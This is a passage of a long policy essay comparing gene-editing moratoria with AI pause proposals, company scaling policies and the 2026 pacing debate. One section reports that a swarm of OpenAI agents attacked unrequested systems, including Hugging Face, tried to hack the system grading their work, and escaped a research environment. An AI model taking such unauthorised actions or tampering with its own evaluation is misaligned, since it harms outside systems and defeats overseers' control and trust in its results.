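In March 2019 Eric Lander, the head of the Broad Institute, and 17 colleagues called for an explicit moratorium in *Nature*. Four of the 18, including Lander and Berg, had been on the 2015 committee. The group thought the earlier statements had been too weak and that scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans had failed to stop him. They wanted every country to pledge not to allow any clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it consulted other countries, had broad support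 at home and gave public notice, perhaps two years ahead. They did not ask for a treaty. The director of the NIH supported them.

Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, objected that a moratorium would be rigid and hard to undo. This objection is strange, because the proposed moratorium had an end date and the 2015 preconditions did not. Doudna thought the call mostly repeated what scientists had already said, and she preferred strict regulation. Other critics pointed out that someone like He Jiankui would have ignored a moratorium too. They were probably right, but a clear pledge might have made it easier for his confidants to see that they should report him.

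Governments did not adopt the proposal and relied instead on existing laws, which were stricter than the summit statements. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly allowed it. A third summit, in London in 2023, again called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

In May 2025 professional and industry groups, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members mostly develop treatments for people already born. They have no heritable editing to give up, and another scandal could turn the public against their own work, so the pledge has almost no depth by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. It could still matter, because these groups influence who gets invited to conferences and hired by respectable companies.

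### The companies of 2025

They issued the call as several startups were preparing to take embryo editing into clinics. Undark quotes Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who studied embryo editing for six years and had seen no sign that anyone wanted to use it clinically. "Suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one," he said.

Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded, with about $30 million. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) names Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband among the backers. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, Long said that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. The 2020 survey listed the Emirates among five countries whose prohibitions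 had exceptions, so the company might need to qualify for one. Long also reported that executives had privately mentioned a couple interested in taking part. Lucas Harrington, the company's founder, called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown the method to be safe.

Bootstrap Bio's plans were more definite. Bloomberg reported in June 2025, in a story carried by Jewish World Review, that the company had considered starting human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has its own business regulations, and a company there has sold an experimental gene therapy to adults. But the country's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional, which makes Honduras a doubtful base for trials that would have to last through a nine-month pregnancy.

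Manhattan Genomics, in New York, stopped work at the end of 2025, less than a year after it started. Its co-founder Cathy Tie, formerly He Jiankui's partner, had told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Her co-founder blamed a separate entity that Tie had set up in the Cayman Islands, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. The center campaigns against heritable editing and has little sympathy for Tie, who called the dispute a matter of corporate governance.

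In March 2026 Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and described itself as "solely focused on research". She hopes to get around the federal prohibition by using state "right to try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. At least publicly, one of the founders most determined to edit embryos had decided to try to change the law at home rather than move abroad.

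The founders' main defence is medical. Harrington argues that treating a sick adult is difficult and usually cannot reverse the damage (Piquard, 2026, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies*). Tie also considers the technology inevitable, as she says in the headline of her interview with Kleeman (2026), *‘There is no way to stop this’*. She hopes to sell the technology, so she has an interest in calling it inevitable.

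Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, replies that couples at risk can nearly always use ordinary IVF and choose an unaffected embryo. The exceptions are couples who would pass the disease to every embryo. Undark cites an analysis of 19 genetic disorders that put births to such couples at fewer than a dozen a year in the United States. If each couple paid $50,000, ten times Harrington's upper estimate of the cost, total revenue would be less than $600,000 a year. Preventive's investors have put in fifty times that amount. There may be thousands of eligible couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but few could pay American prices.

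A profitable company would therefore probably have to edit embryos that parents could have screened instead, or sell enhancement. Preventive says it is interested only in disease, but Max Berry, a co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, presented a slide at a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 saying that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". He thought most of the room wanted a smarter baby, which nobody can make by editing. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence traits like intelligence, and Dieter Egli, a geneticist at Columbia University, thinks scientists could probably change only three or four in one embryo, or perhaps five at most.

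### Has the work moved abroad?

No company is known to have transferred an edited embryo to a woman. The United Arab Emirates and Honduras appear in reports about plans, but no clinic in either country is known to offer the procedure. He Jiankui and Rebrikov both worked in their own countries, so neither is an example of relocation.

Mitochondrial replacement, a closely related procedure, did move to countries with looser rules. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and have a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy who carried mitochondria from a donor. Zhang had put the mother's chromosomes into the donor's egg in New York, then sent the embryo to Mexico to start the pregnancy, which American rules did not allow. He told *New Scientist* that in Mexico "there are no rules". The next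 year the US Food and Drug Administration told him to stop marketing the technique. Clinics in Ukraine and Greece later offered or tested it.

Zhang's case shows how little has to move. He used a laboratory he already had and needed only one foreign clinic for a step that takes minutes. Patients often travel for fertility treatment anyway, and they bring the child home, where no government is going to punish the baby. A norm that dozens of countries support can thus fail to protect children if one country allows the last step. (Training a frontier AI model takes far more equipment, and a later section asks whether it could move as easily.)

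But the American ban was still in force ten years after the birth in Mexico, and Tie was still waiting for legislation before offering mitochondrial replacement in the United States. One permissive jurisdiction lets some customers avoid a ban but doesn't end it.

### What raises the price

In the United States, a company can use private money to edit embryos in a laboratory, but since December 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is a clause in an annual spending law, so Congress has to renew it each year. A House subcommittee left it out in 2019, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later. A patient company with good lobbyists might find it easier to get the clause removed than to build a clinic in Honduras.

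Patents also give scientists some control. The Broad Institute licenses two of the most precise editing methods, and it told Undark that its written licences prohibit any germline use in humans. A licence is a contract, so it would still bind a company that moved abroad. But the institute could not use its patents to stop an unlicensed team in a country where it holds none.

The most important restraint may be other people's refusal to help. A company needs embryologists, a clinic and eventually a doctor willing to treat the mother, and the people involved would be risking their careers. He Jiankui avoided such refusals by deceiving some of his staff, which would be much harder for a closely watched company. He is also still subject to Chinese authority, and in May 2025 Tie wrote that China would not let him leave the country. Governments could also make it a crime for their citizens to use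 a clinic abroad, as Italy did with surrogacy in 2024, although few parents would be easy to catch.

These deterrents weaken as the technique improves. In 2020 Egli's team found that CRISPR failed to repair a faulty gene in about half of the embryos and sometimes destroyed a whole chromosome. In June 2026 his team reported much better results with base editing, a newer method that changes single genetic letters without cutting through both strands of DNA. According to Zimmer (2026), the researchers found none of the earlier extensive damage, though some embryos were still mosaics. Egli said the method was not ready for clinics. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for disease risk and for traits such as intelligence, is supporting the next stage of his work and hopes to offer editing eventually.

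This research is legal, and the 2015 statement encouraged it. Its results are also the kind of spillover that helps outsiders most, because a clinic in a permissive country could use the published method without repeating years of work. Urnov called the results a "how-to manual" for people who want to improve babies. If scientists in New York solve the mosaic problem, a company abroad will have much less left to do, and it will find doctors and customers more easily once the procedure looks safe. Few people would judge it safe based on the three children born in China, because nobody independent has ever evaluated their health.

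## 2023 to June 2026: the AI pause letter and company promises to stop

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. It cited precedents from biology, saying that society had already paused human cloning, changes to the human germline and gain-of-function research.

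### A pause without insiders

The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange that quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and companies could keep making existing systems safer and more accurate. OpenAI had suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and the signers said that point had come.

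More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and announced the finished model in December. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. A six-month pause might therefore have delayed OpenAI's work very little, but the company did not agree to one.

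Scientists who would otherwise have done the experiments signed the biologists' letters of 1974 and 2012, including Boyer and Cohen in 1974 and Fouchier and Kawaoka in 2012. Most people who signed the 2023 AI pause letter were not training a large model. No company had promised to pause, so there was no compliance to measure.

### The debate of 2023

That September Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would favour the less careful. She thought AI was too valuable, economically and militarily, for every government to join. Under a partial pause, she argued, cautious companies would comply, but their least cautious researchers would take jobs in countries without a pause, perhaps remotely, and governments there would court investment to get ahead.

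Belrose also thought safety research needs strong models to experiment on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and she thought they had produced little of use.

Belrose also worried that chips would keep improving while training was paused, and that companies would exploit the whole improvement at once when the pause ended. Researchers call this a compute overhang. A sudden jump in capability is dangerous because it leaves less time to find and fix faults than gradual progress does. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years, which would make it 16 times greater after a ten-year pause. But at that rate it grows by only about 15 percent in six months. Unless companies spent those months stockpiling chips, her objection was much stronger against a long pause than against the one the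 signers had requested.

Supporters answered that the signers had asked all key actors to pause, though Belrose could fairly reply that a partial pause was the likelier result. Advocates of a longer halt wanted to ban chip exports to countries that stayed out, which would slow those countries too. Others suggested pausing just before AI became dangerous, so that researchers would have the best possible models to study, and resuming before rivals caught up. A leading company could do this alone by using up its lead. But nobody knew how to tell when AI was about to become dangerous or when rivals were about to catch up.

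In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. No test can prove an AI system safe to people who fear it will hide its intentions, so he expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default and to become more nervous about lifting it as the overhang grew.

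Enforcement would also become harsher. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result in computer vision had been halving about every nine months. If other kinds of AI improved as fast, a legal limit on computing power would have to fall to a sixteenth of its original level within three years to block the same capabilities. He thought maintaining such a limit for decades would probably require a global police state.

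Some advocates, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, openly wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt, so they did not mind how long it lasted. Others hoped that as more people came to believe in the danger, a taboo would make much of the policing unnecessary. Barnett accepted that if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, a police state would be better. He disagreed with the advocates mainly about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, which in 2023 was mostly theoretical.

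No major AI power had imposed a pause by December 2026, so Belrose's prediction of migration and Barnett's fear of a permanent ban remain untested. Belrose's point about research has held up better. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now calls the 2023 letter premature. Amodei argues that the models of the time could not deceive people or act as coherent agents, and that studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Anthropic would have had to stop under the pause, but he made this argument in an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

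### Promises with a trigger

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and said it would keep testing its models for them. A model that reached a danger level would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of its weights, the numbers needed to copy it. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

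Anthropic (2026) credits this policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. The promise was easy to make because a company can make it on its own and gives up nothing until a model becomes dangerous. The company also chooses the danger level, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed.

Each of the three companies left itself some freedom if a competitor went ahead without equal safeguards:

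- **Anthropic**, in a footnote to its version of October 2024, said it might lower its required safeguards in that case, because its own models would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.
- **OpenAI**, in its framework of April 2025, allowed itself to adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the competitor had done. It would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the competitor.
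- **Google DeepMind**, in its framework of February 2025, described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone applies them. Its own adoption could depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's clause was the most demanding of the three, and Google DeepMind's was the loosest. Even OpenAI's allows a slow decline, because a company can stay slightly above its worst competitor while that competitor gets worse. All three promises were therefore partly conditional before 2026, although people often described them as unilateral.

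### The call for a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, over four times as many as signed the 2023 letter.

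The sentence gives no reasons, but it is fairly clear why people who had watched the earlier request fail would want a prohibition. A voluntary halt restrains only the companies that agree to it, and in 2023 none did. A law also covers unwilling companies within a country's borders, so a company that wants to stop need not fear losing ground to domestic competitors. The 2023 signers had already named government action as their fallback.

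The narrower target also helps, because a company can give up superintelligence without withdrawing anything it sells, much as biologists could give up mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. The company would still have to abandon the research leading to superintelligence, and the disputes would start over that research.

The statement, like the 2015 summit on gene editing, does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. A prohibition in one country would not bind foreign developers, so it would need a treaty or some other way to restrain them. A ban with no end date and a very demanding condition for lifting it would be the outcome Barnett feared.

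### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the general promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the safety levels "implicitly" required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its safety procedures.

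Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. The plans and recommendations differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development work, tests of its models' behaviour and a report that outsiders review, but it does not guarantee any level of safety.

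Two duties to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these roughly as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
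| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has catastrophic risk contained | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |

A company can pause alone without falling behind if it is clearly ahead, as Roussel and colleagues also suggest based on their model, and it can match its rivals' caution if they are all careful. But neither duty applies in a close race with one careless competitor, the situation that worries people most. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. If any of them came close to building a highly capable model, Anthropic would struggle to find strong evidence that every competitor was careful.

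Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

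In its announcement Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- **The tests were ambiguous.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.
- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that reaching a danger level would persuade them to regulate everyone. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth instead.
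- **One company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards.** The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and openly backing away from the promise was better than keeping it in name only.

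The main argument holds for a weakest-link risk, such as a competitor's uncontrollable system. It is weaker for misuse, which is closer to an additive risk because each additional dangerous model gives criminals another chance. It also leaves out spillover, since a leader that stops would also slow its followers.

Anthropic still promised to perform several duties. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and submit the report to outside reviewers if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details. It must keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as the existing ones. Staff can report violations anonymously, and outsiders check about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risk that competitors pose anyway, its board and its Long-Term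 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The board can change any of these rules after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect.

Readers asked whether Anthropic could still choose to pause. In April the company clarified that it could whenever it thought a pause appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

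### The critics and Anthropic's answer

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so it was entitled to revise it. But people value a promise to stop because it should hold even when stopping would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected to be in that position.

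The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed the revision among nine complaints about Anthropic. Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic wants to "raise the bar for the entire industry" by example, which works only if the company is at the frontier. According to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he defended the revision as necessary for flexibility.

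On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. They say the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". The list of signers drew attention for its three Fields medallists and its Nobel and Turing laureates, and also for its range. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that it includes both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures six days after the statement was published.

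The center's announcement cited the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause. "Weakened" is a fair description of that change, but "quietly" is not, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation on the day it took effect. The signers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

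Amodei's October reply had already dealt with much of this. In November he restated his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can make it safe. If Anthropic ever stopped believing this, he writes, it would stop. That is still a promise to halt, but only Anthropic can tell whether its condition has been met.

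The disagreement depends partly on how much companies copy each other. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks because Anthropic had written one, its retreat may also make it easier for them to retreat. As a precedent, the Future of Life Institute's index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

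### Which promises took effect

No company is known to have stopped training a model because its safeguards were not ready. The promises did have a smaller effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that a new model had reached the danger level for chemical and biological weapons, so it activated the stricter safeguards its policy required. These included automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it did this "at reasonable costs" to its operations, and some other companies have added similar filters.

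The danger level for AI that can do AI research was harder to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, dropping the old promise just as it was becoming more likely to matter. The new version was probably in preparation well before then, so the timing is weak evidence of motive.

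The largest sacrifice on record for the sake of restraint was Anthropic's delayed release of its first Mythos models. The company had the models in February 2026 but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei estimates that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He presents the delay as a choice, and most of it came after the company had given up its duty to pause. This supports his claim that Anthropic will accept real losses for safety without a binding promise. But a voluntary delay gives competitors and governments much less to rely on than a binding promise would, because they could not have known in advance that the company would wait.

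The delay gave defenders four months to find and fix weaknesses before the model became generally available. Meanwhile, outside developers kept working. In October, eight months after it first had Mythos, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could exploit software flaws nearly as well as Mythos could.

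## July to December 2026: AI companies propose to slow down together

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacked the means to slow them all together. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

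Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers, and the total later reached 1,386. Unlike most signers of the 2023 letter, these people worked for the companies that build frontier models. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. But they asked for less than the 2023 signers had. They wanted the world to be able to slow down later if necessary, and committed nobody to slowing down in the meantime.

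Some added personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought a slowdown would work only if it was international, and that a badly designed one could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

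Critics accused the signers of being naive about China and of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor established companies. According to The AI Daily Brief, they also asked why AI companies needed Washington to stop work the companies could stop themselves. A fair answer is that a player in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to go first. But Schulman had a point, because companies needed no new law to start working out how a slowdown would operate.

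IFP, an American think tank, responded with a more specific proposal. It wants the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them.

### The essay of 12 September

In January 2026 Amodei considered it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) contrasts this view with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Amodei published on 12 September. In it, he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly and gives two reasons for changing his mind.

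The first is that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

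His own staff were also putting pressure on him. That week Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. One was Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

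Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Some bank regulators work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
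3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He stressed that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought spending even an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

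Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the timeline. Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company was by then part of SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. All three also agreed to admit outside evaluators, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026).

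The heads of four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. None announced a slower schedule, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, then launched an AI company within months.

### Slowing by the length of the lead

Amodei still thinks China limits how much democracies can slow down. He writes that their pacing will be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies were eight months ahead, for example, they could delay for a total of eight months before projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pulled ahead.

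He fears that such projects could lose control of their systems, which he says American companies are carefully preventing. If they kept control, he fears they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

On this view, any part of their lead that companies use up by slowing down in 2026 will not be available later, when models are more dangerous and perhaps also easier to learn from. Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead as well as use it. He asks Washington to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to keep Chinese developers from using foreign data centres over the internet.

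The earlier delay formula suggests that his limit is too strict if Chinese developers rely on American work, because a slowdown in the United States would then slow them too. The essay *America First* makes this argument about open models from the rest of the world, though it describes the argument as speculation. It adds that companies could delay releasing new capabilities without slowing their internal progress much. This would protect the lead by giving followers less to copy, but it would do little to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a research environment.

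Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead consists of. The United States might have the best model while China uses AI in more factories and vehicles. In his view, the important lead is a specific gap that changes what one country can do to the other, such as launch a cyberattack that the other cannot detect or repair. The choice of measures is a serious problem for a policy that limits caution to the length of the lead, because a government that wants to go faster can choose the measure that shows the smallest lead.

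Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time, and prompt it to act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development. He is less convincing when he accuses Amodei of assuming that AI would obey China but might escape American control, because the passage he quotes covers both possibilities.

### From a weapons ban to a global pause

For the third step, Amodei describes a ladder of possible international agreements, from bans on narrow uses that every government has reason to oppose, such as developing biological weapons, up to a full pause. He thinks any agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that a violation would not be catastrophic, because one country that cheated on a broad agreement could shift the global balance of power.

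The test ban of 1963, which covered only explosions that its members could detect from a distance, supports starting with a low rung. But Amodei's example of a low rung is hard to verify. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in 1975, and a state that used AI to make biological weapons would be at least as hard to catch. Members would still give up little under a ban, because most have already renounced such weapons.

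In December Amodei said he would support a pause only as a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against delays by the United States alone, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). He also doubted that a joint halt would last, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026). He preferred a mix of national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

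China's first official response to the September essay was hostile. It came from the commerce ministry two days later (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry had an obvious reason to object, since Amodei wanted China to join a slowdown while denying it the chips to catch up. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium also preserved an American advantage, which gave Khrushchev a reason to end it. Export controls make it less risky for the US to slow down, but they probably make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

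No Chinese company endorsed the essay on 12 September, and Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. But Chinese academics had been following the subject. A governance centre at Fudan University had analysed an earlier Anthropic proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier training together, and pointed out its strict limitations.

The two governments agreed on a small measure during President Xi's visit to the United States in late September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it. The hotline may help the two sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not restrict what either develops.

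### Objections in Washington and Silicon Valley

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause before the essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September, according to the Center for American Progress. At the time, he was expected to lead the American delegation in talks with China, although according to one report the talks would not cover AI. His objection applies to a unilateral pause, not to one that would begin only if China joined. Finding out whether China would join is a reason to hold such talks.

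President Trump went further in his objection, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". He was willing to consider guardrails, but thought that "very negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. Someone who expects a huge benefit from winning and sees little danger would prefer to continue even if China stopped, so better inspections in China would not change that person's mind. Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

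Some company leaders also disagreed with Amodei, including Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had argued a month earlier that delaying American model releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. That would be true only if a month's delay decided the contest, which is doubtful when American companies are often months apart themselves.

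David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. His suspicion was reasonable, since a company can easily endorse a slowdown it doesn't want. But his test would not distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones, because in an assurance game even a company that wants everyone to slow down continues until it can trust the others to do the same. Evaluators inside each company are more useful, because they could give the companies reason to trust each other.

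The companies also faced financial pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the September statements. A real slowdown would also affect much more than the companies. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Martin, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. Martin thinks the two companies saw a prisoner's dilemma in which neither would slow down without some assurance about the other.

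Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects from the opposite direction to Sacks. He agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company can benefit from a slowdown that keeps it in first place, even if its fears are genuine.

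### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Trump dismissed the warnings, he and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI.) The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and according to Amodei, it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord brought in Meta, whose head had opposed any delay, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. Neither deadline requires a company to train or release its models more slowly, which may be why all six agreed.

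Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

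Downs and colleagues would expect members to keep commitments like these, because they require so little. Both documents could still be useful later, because auditors and shared incident reports would make a real slowdown easier to check if the auditors can see how a company trains its models as well as how it sells them.

### The waiting period

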